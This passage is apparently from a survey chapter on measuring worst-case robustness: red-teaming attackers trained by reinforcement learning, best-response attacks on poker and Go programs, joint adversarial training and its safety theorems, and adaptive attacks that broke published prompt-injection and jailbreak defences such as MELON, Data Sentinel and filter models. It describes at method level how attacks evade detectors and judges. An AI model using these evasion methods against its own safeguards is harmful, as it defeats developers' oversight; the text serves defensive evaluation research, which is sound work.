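The attacker then needs an objective that an optimiser can use. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper from Nvidia, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a small language model to attack other, fixed language models. A larger model turns each stated goal into a scoring guide, and a judge model uses it to decide whether the target's reply meets the goal. The attacker gets a low reward if its output contains no readable attack, a slightly higher one if the attack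 is readable but fails, and a high one if the attack works.

The attacker can learn the right format for attacks from the middle reward, but not whether a failed attack came close to working. An attacker that always fails gets no useful feedback, as may have happened in the chess tests of AlphaZero. One solution is a curriculum, in which the attacker practises on weaker versions of the defender before facing the full system. The defender still counts as fixed, because the evaluator chooses the versions in advance and none of them learns from the attacks.

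Timbers and colleagues used a curriculum to train an attacker against AlphaZero in Go. AlphaZero simulates possible continuations before each move, and more simulations generally make it stronger. The attacker first trained against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Attackers that trained only against the 800-simulation defenders won roughly 20% of games against one version and 40% against another. With the curriculum, the win rate rose to around 90%.

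The experiment also shows why a stopping rule can't prove the search has finished. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have reported less than half the rate that a better-trained attacker could reach. A stated rule still helps because it keeps the evaluator from stopping at a convenient moment. Timbers and colleagues trained for 100,000 learning steps and generally reported the average over the last five updates of the attacker's network, so one lucky update couldn't determine the score.

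Padmakumar and colleagues kept the version of the attacker with the best average results against two target models on 100 validation prompts. This suits their aim of building a general-purpose attacker. An evaluator who wants to find the worst case for one particular system should choose the version by its results on that system alone, since the version with the best average may not be the strongest against it.

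The final measurement should use cases that played no part in training or choosing the attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues used 29,400 prompts built from goals the attacker had never trained on. They also replaced the judge with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Replacing the judge guards against an attacker that has learned to fool the judge instead of the target. The trained attackers still did better than the original, untrained model on these new goals.

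### Local best response

The simplest attacks on a frozen defender need no training. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, by Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling, introduced local best response, which plays directly against a poker program whose strategy it can query. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any number of their remaining chips.

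Local best response has no access to the defender's cards, so it tracks a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs. At the start of a hand, all pairs that don't conflict with its own cards are equally likely. When the defender acts, the method multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the defender would act that way with those cards, then rescales the results to add up to one. This use of Bayes' rule is exact because the defender's strategy is known and fixed.

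The method then works out the average value of each action it is considering. It assumes that the defender may fold immediately, but that otherwise both players check or call until the end, so that nobody bets any more. If there is no earlier bet to match, a new bet of size B into a pot of size M is worth

f × M + (1 − f) × [w × (M + B) − (1 − w) × B],

where f is the probability that the defender folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if the defender stays in. For example, suppose the pot is 4, the attacker bets 4, the defender folds 30% of the time, and the attacker wins 45% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (0.45 × 8 − 0.55 × 4) = 2.18. If the attacker's overall chance of winning is 50%, checking is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the attacker bets.

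Local best response looks only one action ahead, so it can miss better plans. However, it always plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the defender's exploitability.

The bound showed that leading poker programs could lose far more than they did in matches against each other. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winner of each match between the top three programs won by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is a forced bet that serves as a unit of money.) Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs along with two older entrants. Local best response won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each, at 97.5% confidence. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75. Third-placed Act1 lost less to local best response than second-placed Slumbot did, even though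 Slumbot had beaten Act1 head to head.

Most of the weakness came from the way these programs simplify poker. They group similar hands, allow only a few bet sizes, solve the smaller game, and map each real situation to the nearest one they have solved. Local best response does not group its own hands, so it could beat most of the programs by large margins even when it used only bet sizes from their simplified games.

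### When fewer options make the attack stronger

Local best response can do worse when it gets more options, whereas a true best response can't, because it can ignore them. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, local best response won 0.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot. It won 3.76 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call for the first two rounds and allowed the same bets only afterwards. Without the restriction, it tends to make large bets early, before it has learned much about the defender's cards or let the pot grow.

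The same problem appears against a player that calls every bet regardless of its cards. With 200 big blinds on each side, the best response is to wait for the last shared card and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of all hands, and the attacker wins three quarters of these bets, for an average of 200 × 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response goes all in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, but later cards sometimes lower that chance. It won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in any round and 49 when it had to wait until the third round.

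Another of Lisý and Bowling's programs distinguished every possible hand, but its strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all in. An exact best response using the same four actions won 0.09 big blinds per hand against it, while local best response lost 0.54.

When the researchers gave local best response 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40 from the same program. The program was built for only certain bet sizes and had to treat every other bet as one of those, and the attacker could profit from the difference. The exact answer of 0.09 was therefore correct for a threat model with four actions but far too low for real no-limit poker. An evaluator can compute a perfect best response within a narrow threat model and still miss most of the danger outside it.

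### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on the rule of thumb that, in poker, play after the current action consists of checks and calls. Many other games have no equally simple rule, so Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns how good each situation is for the attacker, and combined this with a deeper search. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, is named after information set Monte Carlo tree search, a way of searching games with hidden information.

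Before each move, the attacker simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation starts by sampling the hidden information, such as the defender's cards, from the exact probabilities given by Bayes' rule. On the attacker's turns, the search favours moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, and on the defender's turns it takes a move from the defender's own policy. A simulation ends when it finishes the game or reaches a situation the search hasn't yet stored, in which case the network estimates that situation's value. The attacker then chooses its real move according to how often the simulations tried each option. The network trains on the outcomes of full games and on the choices the search made.

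Because ISMCTS-BR uses the defender's policy in its search, it can find and set traps that this particular defender would fall for. Ordinary self-play search assumes that the opponent is also looking for good moves, so it avoids traps that a strong opponent would see through. Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo uses similar access to the defender's network.

Running the full defender inside every simulation can take too much computation. AlphaZero searches before each move, so Timbers and colleagues simulated its moves for the attacker using only its network's initial output, without search. In the scored games, AlphaZero used its normal 800 simulations. An inaccurate model of the defender may lead the attacker to a weaker strategy, but it can't inflate the score, because the scored games are played against the real defender.

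### Checking the attacks against exact answers

For some simple poker players, researchers can calculate the exact result of a best response. Timbers and colleagues used these players to measure how far their learned attack and local best response fall short of that result. The table gives results for limit hold'em, a smaller version of the game with fixed bet sizes. The figures are the attacker's winnings in big blinds per hand, summed over the two seats, with the share of the exact result in brackets.

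| Defender | Exact best response | Learned attack | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.27 (97%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 7.96 (90%) | 5.69 (65%) |

Local best response does slightly better than the learned attack against the player that always calls, because its rule of thumb describes that player exactly. The rule is wrong for the random player, which often folds or raises later in the hand, so local best response misses about a third of the available winnings. The learned attack doesn't assume such a rule, but it has to learn from play and falls slightly short of the exact answer even against the player that always calls.

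The learned attack also came close to the exact answer in smaller games. Against a random player, it gained 98% of the possible reward in Leduc poker, and between 95% and 99% in small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard. In the last two games, the researchers also tested it against players made by CFR+, an algorithm that approaches a Nash equilibrium through repeated play. They stopped CFR+ after ten rounds to leave some weaknesses, and the attack achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact result.

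These percentages probably make the method look somewhat better than it would against an unfamiliar, strong defender. Timbers and colleagues say that testing against the simple poker players was particularly helpful in developing the algorithm, so those players weren't an independent test. As exploitability approaches zero, even a small absolute error becomes a large percentage error. Evaluators most need the method for nearly optimal players and large systems, where it is hardest to check.

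Chess and full-size Go have no exact answers to compare with. The version of the paper published in 2022 reports that the attack won 100% of the possible reward against a random player in Go and 90% in chess, assuming that a perfect attacker would win every game. A random player should be easy to beat, so the chess result suggests that the learned attack missed some easy wins. It is also a reason for caution in treating the later chess versions of AlphaZero as robust because the same kind of attacker failed to exploit them.

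### Why one attack is not enough

Results against Slumbot show that the ranking of attacks can depend on details of the set-up. The learned attack, using four betting actions from the first round onwards, won 1.26 big blinds per hand from the reconstructed program. Local best response won less when it could act freely from the start, with 0.52 using only folds and calls and 0.76 using 56 bet sizes. But when Lisý and Bowling restricted it to checking and calling in the first two rounds, it won 4.02 with the same four actions as the learned attack. With this restriction, which drew on knowledge of poker, a simple method won more than three times as much as a large learning system that lacked that knowledge.

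The order reversed against a player that calls half the time and otherwise raises at random. The learned attack won 47.9 big blinds per hand in no-limit hold'em, compared with 24.4 for the best version of local best response. An evaluator who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated how exploitable either this player or Slumbot is.

Comparisons between defenders have the same problem. The two Go programs that lost about 20% and 40% of their games to attackers trained without the curriculum had learned to judge positions in different ways. The one that lost 40% was the stronger player, beating the other in roughly three quarters of their games. Timbers and colleagues take this to show that head-to-head play can favour the more exploitable program. That may be right, but attackers trained with the curriculum later won around 90% of their games, so the first attackers had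 missed most of the weakness. The 20-point gap could come more from how hard each program was for that attacker to learn to beat than from any difference in their true worst cases.

An evaluator can run several attacks and use the highest score, after checking it on new cases. Adding another valid attack can raise the estimate but not lower it. The attacks should differ in how they search, because two versions of the same method may miss the same weaknesses. It also helps to test the attacks on a defender with a known weakness, as Timbers and colleagues did with the simple poker players. For the email assistant, a developer could plant a flaw in a copy of the system and see whether the attacker finds it. If the attacker misses it, then its failure to find a flaw in the original is weak evidence that none exists.

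## How joint training works and what its guarantees assume

Several papers prove that joint training, or the equilibrium it is meant to reach, gives a robust defender. Most of the proofs are short, and their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

### The min-max objective

Much of the work on joint training starts from the objective that Madry and colleagues used for image classifiers. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, state it as

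min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>‖η‖ ≤ ε</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x + η), y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, η is the attacker's change to the image, and ε is the largest change the threat model allows. The classifier f has weights θ. The loss ℓ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over the data.

The inner loop is the attacker. It changes an image in small steps that raise the loss, and whenever the total change η exceeds the limit, it brings η back within the limit. The outer loop is the defender, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The inner loop then has to start again, because its changes were chosen to raise the loss under the old weights.

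If the inner loop always found the true maximum, the outer loop would minimise the defender's worst-case loss. In practice, the inner loop finds only a learned approximation of the best response, so the defender trains on attacks that may be weaker than the strongest possible ones.

In this scheme, the attacker keeps nothing from one round to the next. Attackers for language models usually have their own weights, which carry over between rounds, so they can build on what they have learned. They can also get stuck or forget attacks that used to work.

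### Self-play, alternating rounds and populations

In simultaneous self-play, each player trains against the other's current version. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for games in which both players have the same role. Both start with the same random policy (the rule for choosing actions). The algorithm updates one player's policy and then copies it to the other. Some versions also use randomly chosen older copies as opponents. Training stops when each side wins about half its games. This is a weak sign of convergence because any policy is evenly matched against a copy of itself, even one that always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

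At each step of Liu and colleagues' self-play training, the shared model rewrites a batch of requests as attacks and answers them, a judge model scores the results, and the algorithm updates the shared model's weights. Because the roles have opposite rewards, the algorithm compares attacks only with other attacks and replies only with other replies to determine which to reinforce. The researchers found this separation critical. If training converged, neither role could do better by changing its behaviour while the other stayed the same.

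*MAGIC* uses separate models for the attacker and defender, on the grounds that opposite goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions. It trains the defender for 15 steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker for 15 steps against the frozen defender, and stops after about 200 steps. Alternating training has converged when neither model can improve during its own turn, but a model that fails to improve in 15 steps might still improve with more training or a different search.

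Population methods keep earlier opponents to keep players from forgetting how to beat them. In fictitious self-play, each player learns a response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Double oracle keeps a list of strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists. It then searches all possible strategies for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds these responses to the lists, and repeats.

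In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players' lists start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both players add it. The equilibrium is now for both to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors, so both add scissors. With all three moves listed, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability. No response beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game because it adds at least one new strategy in every round until it stops, and the number of strategies is finite.

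Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) trains the new responses by reinforcement learning, because exact responses are infeasible to compute in large games. If training never finds scissors, PSRO stops with both players choosing paper and no apparent way to improve. The email example has the same problem, since training never produced attack A3.

Each round of double oracle or PSRO includes a frozen-defender experiment, because the defender's mixture stays fixed during the search for a new attack. The finished defender is also a mixture, so the developer has to keep several models and draw one at random for each game.

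### Best responses that never settle

Alternating rounds can fail even when the game has a simple solution. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a linear classifier, which chooses between two classes using the sign of a weighted sum of a data point's features.

In their game, each feature has its own μ, and averages μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. If |μ| is at most ε, the attacker can make the two class averages meet or swap, and the researchers call the feature non-robust.

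Suppose μ is 0.2, ε is 0.5, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker's best response is to lower the feature by 0.5 in the positive class and raise it by 0.5 in the negative class. The feature now averages −0.3 in the positive class, so a classifier trained on the shifted data won't give it a positive weight. If the new weight is negative, the attacker reverses the shift, the feature averages 0.7 in the positive class, and the next classifier won't give it a negative weight. Although both sides play a best response every time, the weight can settle only at zero.

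Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier's weights never converge for a class of data with one fairly reliable feature and many weak, non-robust ones, because the classifier keeps relying on the weak features. The proof assumes that the attacker's limit is more than twice the average of each weak feature and that the classifier has a strong enough penalty on large weights.

Yet this game has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. All its equilibria use the same classifier, which ignores the non-robust features. In the example, the attacker at equilibrium shifts the feature by 0.2 instead of 0.5. The feature then averages zero in both classes, and the classifier gives it no weight. The attacker gains nothing by shifting it further, because the feature can't affect the result without weight.

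Alternating best responses miss this solution because the attacker never has a reason to choose a shift of 0.2. A larger shift does more damage while the classifier's weight on the feature is positive, and every shift is equally good for the attacker once the weight is zero. The shift of 0.2 matters only because it stops the classifier from using the feature again, and the attacker gets no reward for that.

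In this game, the worst shift has a simple formula. A developer can put it into the min-max objective and minimise the worst-case loss directly, which Balcan and colleagues show produces a robust classifier. The objective is therefore sound here, and the failure comes from fitting the defender completely to the last attack. Practical training usually takes smaller steps, so the proof doesn't cover it exactly. However, Balcan and colleagues also saw standard adversarial training fail to converge in experiments, and Guo and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining attacker and defender need not converge even in simple two-player games.

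### Should the attacker maximise the defender's loss?

Robey and colleagues argue that the usual objective gives the attacker the wrong goal. A developer wants to reduce the share of images the classifier gets wrong, but that share changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient methods can't minimize it directly. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

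The substitute is an upper limit on the error, which suits the defender because lowering the limit forces the error down too. But the attacker can raise the limit without causing any errors.

For example, suppose a classifier chooses among ten labels and the attacker can make one of two changes. The first change gives the correct label a probability of 0.12 and the other nine about 0.098 each. The classifier is very unsure but still right, and the loss is 3.1 bits. The second gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 1.2 bits. An attacker that maximises the loss therefore chooses the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

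Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The attacker searches separately for each wrong label and keeps the change with the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, the attack works; otherwise, no permitted change would. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the two players optimise different quantities and the game is no longer zero-sum.

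The criticism is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the game would still be zero-sum if both players could optimise the error rate itself. Robey and colleagues start from that version. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their attack matched AutoAttack, a strong standard test. Their training also avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues. But even with the better-chosen goal, the trained classifiers were only about as robust as those from standard adversarial training.

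### A claimed proof of convergence

Guo and colleagues claim a provable defence for two-player games, under the same threat model as *Adversarial Policies*. They first show that an equilibrium policy has the best possible worst case, as in any two-player zero-sum game.

The paper's more ambitious claim is that its training method, PATROL, converges to an equilibrium even when the value function is not convex-concave. Many convergence proofs rely on the simple curved shape of convex-concave functions. Training problems for neural networks rarely have that shape, so this result would matter a lot for them.

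The guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum Markov games, in which both players observe the current state and each one's gain is the other's loss. An email assistant that must also write good summaries doesn't clearly fit. The proof also establishes convergence only in the limit of endless training, so it doesn't show how close a policy is to equilibrium when a developer stops a run.

A developer who wants to know how robust a particular PATROL policy is still has to attack it. Guo and colleagues attacked their policies in games including simulated robot contests and the strategy game StarCraft II, and found that they resisted existing attacks better than policies from self-play or fictitious play. These results are good evidence about those policies and attacks, but they are separate from the proof.

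### What the safety theorems assume

The theorem of Liu and colleagues guarantees safe replies, meaning replies with a reward of at least zero. But if the defender samples its replies, the theorem guarantees only that their average reward is at least zero. *MAGIC* has a stronger guarantee that covers every reply. It relies on a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

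The proof in *MAGIC* shows that the defender's best possible reward for any prompt is at least zero, because it could always give a safe fallback reply that earns at least that much. A defender that maximises its average reward can give only replies that achieve this best reward, because any worse reply would lower the average. Every reply it might give therefore earns at least zero and is safe.

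This argument does not depend on the attacker's strategy. In effect, the theorem shows that a defender that gives the best available reply to every prompt will give a safe reply whenever one exists. Training such a defender is the hard part, and the theorem assumes it has already been done.

It also assumes that every prompt has a safe reply. This is reasonable for a chatbot that can decline, and the rewards used in *MAGIC* are consistent with it. A safe reply earns 1 and an unsafe one loses 1. The defender gains another 0.5 for refusing a harmful request or not refusing a harmless one, and loses 0.5 otherwise. If the judge labels refusals as safe, refusing earns 1.5 on a harmful request and 0.5 on a harmless one, so the defender can always get a positive reward by refusing. The assumption is harder to defend for a system that acts in the world, such as a self-driving car, which may reach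 a situation where every available action leads to a crash.

"Safe" in both theorems means safe according to the reward model. If this judge mistakes some kind of harmful reply for a safe one, training neither penalizes the defender for giving it nor rewards the attacker for provoking it. Both sides can then be at equilibrium while the defender gives harmful replies. Liu and colleagues found that their safety gains persisted when other judge models did the scoring, which makes it less likely that the defender had only learned to exploit one judge's errors. But the theorems guarantee actual safety only if the judge is right about every reply the equilibrium defender gives.

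Neither theorem shows that training reaches equilibrium, and *MAGIC* describes finding an exact solution as generally intractable for large language models. The defender learns only from the prompts it receives in training, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the best reply to every possible prompt. Whether the defender replies well to new prompts depends on how well it generalises, which neither proof addresses.

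The stronger guarantee in *MAGIC* also doesn't fit the way language models usually produce text. A model that samples from its full output distribution gives every possible reply a nonzero probability, so it can't satisfy a condition that rules out every unsafe reply. Always choosing the most likely next word avoids this problem, and both papers test their models that way, but many deployed systems sample. For them, a limit on the probability of an unsafe reply would be more useful than a theorem that requires that probability to be zero.

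### Does freezing one side cancel the guarantee?

Liu and colleagues argue that holding either player fixed breaks the process needed to reach equilibrium and "nullifies the safety guarantee". Their argument is about how to train a defender and is not an objection to testing a frozen one. If the attacker never changes, the defender may learn to resist only that attacker, and nothing pushes the pair towards equilibrium.

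Measurement is different because the defender has already finished training. If it is an equilibrium defender, freezing its weights doesn't change that. Equilibrium is defined by holding one player's strategy fixed and asking whether the other could gain by switching. Liu and colleagues do this in their proof when they imagine an attacker that always sends the same damaging prompt to an unchanged defender. A frozen-defender test searches for such a prompt. If it finds one, and the judge's verdict is correct, the defender doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

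Joint training does not require both models to change at every moment, as long as each eventually gets to respond to the other. *MAGIC* freezes one model during each block of steps, and double oracle holds the current mixtures fixed while computing new responses.

Still, Liu and colleagues have evidence of a drawback to training an attacker against a fixed defender. When they did this, 86.3% of the attacks used a single tactic, whereas with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This concentration isn't necessarily a problem for an evaluator who wants to know the worst case, since one tactic that always works is enough to establish it, but it gives the developer a poor list of weaknesses to fix.

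The attacker trained against a fixed defender also strayed from the original requests much more often. In some apparent successes, the defender may therefore have answered a different request, so an evaluator should check that each attack still matches the original one.

### Why a falling attack rate is hard to interpret

If the attacker's success rate falls from 60% to 10% during joint training, the defender may have improved, the attacker may have stalled, or the two may be cycling through the same strategies.

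An attacker can stall because the defender has improved. *MAGIC* trains its attacker with a method that makes four attempts at each request and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the four. If all four fail and get the same reward, none is better than average, so the attacker learns nothing from that request. The more often this happens, the slower the attacker improves, even if there is a strong attack it hasn't tried. The paper acknowledges that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on its initial training and the model's capacity.

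A developer who measures the loss only after the defender's turn can miss cycling. In the game of Balcan and colleagues, each new classifier fits the latest attack, so its loss is low just after training. The attacker then reverses the shift, and the loss rises again.

A defender that performs better during training can be less robust to new attacks. Liu and colleagues trained one defender on a fixed set of attacks and another by self-play. During training, the fixed-attack defender quickly approached a perfect safety score and refused more accurately than the self-play defender. But on one set of new adversarial prompts, it gave harmful replies 51% of the time, compared with 27% for the self-play defender.

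Saving old versions of the attacker and defender helps to separate some of the explanations. If older attackers beat the latest defender, the defender has lost some of its earlier robustness and the players may be cycling. If the latest attacker fails against old defenders that earlier attackers could beat, the attacker has got worse. However, these comparisons may not distinguish a generally robust defender from one that has only learned to resist a single line of attackers, because both resist the old attackers and the latest attacker may still beat the old defenders in both cases. Telling them apart takes a new attacker that searches differently.

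*MAGIC* compares saved versions in this way, using 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender adapted, and the results then stabilized, which the paper interprets as reaching an equilibrium. But AutoDAN-turbo, an attack method not used in training, succeeded on 55% of requests against the trained 7-billion-parameter defender. At the equilibrium in the paper's theorem, the rate would be zero. A different model judged these attacks, which could account for some of the gap, but a stalled attacker is a better explanation than an equilibrium.

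### Jointly trained fighters against a new opponent

*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark by Wenzhe Li, Zihan Ding, Seth Karten and Chi Jin, uses new attackers to test several kinds of joint training. The game is Street Fighter, and both players play as Ryu. Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reprints the results.

The researchers first trained a policy against the game's hardest built-in opponent, then used that policy as the starting point for five methods of two-player training. Three of these were fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training. In league training, some agents specialise in exploiting the main agent or the rest of the group. In the other two methods, both players learned at the same time, at the same speed in one and at different speeds in the other.

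The researchers chose the models with the highest Elo ratings from each method. Elo ratings measure playing strength based on wins and losses. They froze each model and trained a new attacker, called an exploiter, against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for models playing on the left and right sides of the screen, with exploiter win rates averaged over three random seeds.

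| Training method | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (against left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Both players learn at the same speed | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Players learn at different speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

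The exploiter won more than 90% of games against eight of the ten jointly trained models, including both from league training. It won 90% and 88% against the other two. *FightLadder* concludes that two-player training makes policies somewhat more robust but that none of the models is close to a Nash equilibrium. The paper measures exploitability by the exploiter's win rate. Because the game is symmetric, no exploiter should win more than half the time against an equilibrium player, so such a player would score about 50%, not zero.

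The league's main advantage was playing strength. By the Elo formula, its best left-hand model should beat the best right-hand model from same-speed training in about 95% of games. But the exploiter won 94% of games against that league model, compared with 96% against the left-hand model from same-speed training. The league model was much stronger against familiar opponents but had almost no protection against a new one. These win rates may understate progress, because a model that is harder to exploit can still lose nearly every game once the attacker has found a reliable trick.

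None of the models was an exceptionally strong player. The built-in opponent, with ratings of 1395 and 1541, ranked above most of them, and human players could beat the models fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

The test may also be unfair to the population methods, because the researchers attacked only one model from each population. PSRO aims for a mixture of models that is hard to exploit, but the models in it may each be weak on their own. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an even mixture of the three moves is hard to exploit, but a defender that always plays the same move can be beaten every round. The results show that the chosen models are highly exploitable, but a PSRO defender that draws a new model from the mixture for each game could be more robust.

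## Language models: finished defences under attack, and models trained with their attackers

The jointly trained Street Fighter models did well against familiar opponents and lost heavily to new ones. Similarly, most published defences for language models stopped nearly every attack their developers tried, then failed when other researchers optimised attacks against them. Models trained together with an attacker have held up better in some tests, but their scores depend heavily on which attacker tests them.

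### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

They used four methods. The gradient method uses the model's internal calculations to find changes to the text that would help the attack. The reinforcement-learning method trains a language model to attack, adjusting its weights according to whether its attempts succeed. The search method keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model vary the better ones. The fourth method was an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

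For each defence, the team chose an attack they thought likely to work, instead of running every method against every defence. They gave each attack plenty of computing power and checked by hand that the successes were not scoring errors. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack method | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | above 95% |
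| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on adversarial examples | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on adversarial examples | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on adversarial examples | Search | 96% |
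| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Search | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a second model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

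These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one using the set-up from its original paper, and those set-ups differ. PIGuard may be a better filter than the other three, or the search may have stopped further from PIGuard's worst case than from theirs.

MetaSecAlign gives the clearest comparison between a static test and an adaptive attack. Its developers had tested it in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent uses tools for jobs such as banking and messaging. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time in the same environment, so the static test had underestimated the worst-case success rate by at least about 94 percentage points.

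Keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action from the first run. An attacker who knew nothing about this still succeeded 76% of the time, because the attacker's search happened to find attacks that worked only in the first run. When the team gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon found attacks designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

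The Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign models were all trained on adversarial examples, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection against new ones. In their view, only optimising attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used there.

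Data Sentinel suggests that this last restriction is serious. Its developers used a min-max objective to make the detector sensitive to adaptive attacks, and in their own tests it missed almost none of them. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past the detector by redefining the terms of the task instead of openly replacing the task. Data Sentinel is a detector, not a complete assistant, so this is only indirect evidence about jointly trained assistants.

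Human attackers did even better than the automated ones. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. Contest participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

The 100% is the combined result of hundreds of people, because a scenario counted as broken if anyone in the contest broke it. It doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search. But the search still fell 31 percentage points short of the worst case on that subset, so an evaluator who had run only the search would have concluded that nearly a third of the cases were safe.

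### What a small attack budget can find

Contests and large optimisation runs are expensive and hard to repeat. *AutoDojo* offers a cheaper, automated test. Its attacker isn't told which defence is in place and receives only the success rate of each injection.

The benchmark keeps a leaderboard of injections, beginning with some from earlier research. In each round, a language model reads the top five, analyses why some attempts failed and what sort of defence might be responsible, and writes a new injection. The benchmark inserts it into text the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and runs the agent on several user requests that involve reading that text. The injection's score is the number of successes. The attacker gets six rounds for each target.

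Even with this small budget, the adaptive attacks exposed weaknesses that fixed attacks had missed. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive ones succeeded 28.0% of the time. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's filter. The increase was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant agent, where the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 4.6%.

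PIGuard's 28.0% is still far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached. The two tests used different set-ups, and Nasr's attacker also had the advantage of access to the filter's confidence score.

*AutoDojo* also compares its attacker with four earlier adaptive attacks, each given the same number of tries against the agent. The best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time against DataFilter, less than half the success rate of the fixed attack. An adaptive attack can therefore be weaker than an old, fixed one, so an evaluator should run both kinds. The limit on tries may have particularly disadvantaged the two methods that train an attacking model, because reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts.

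A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence added to it would look very effective in a static test.

The defences that held up best limit what the agent can do instead of detecting malicious text. CaMeL and ROPE, for example, track where information came from and keep untrusted text from controlling important actions. If their rules are set correctly, rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker get past them. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five agents it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

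The risk also depends on how much the user's request specifies. A user might tell the agent exactly what to do, or might ask it to carry out whatever is on a to-do list at some web address. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything and 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to the outside text. An injection can look like ordinary data in the second case, because the agent is supposed to take instructions from what it reads. The average of 28.0% therefore understates the risk for users who delegate a lot.

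### A defence with low adaptive success rates

A newer defence, RETA, does much better in its developers' tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most defences check whether text looks like an injection, so an attacker can get around them by rewording it. RETA trains the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

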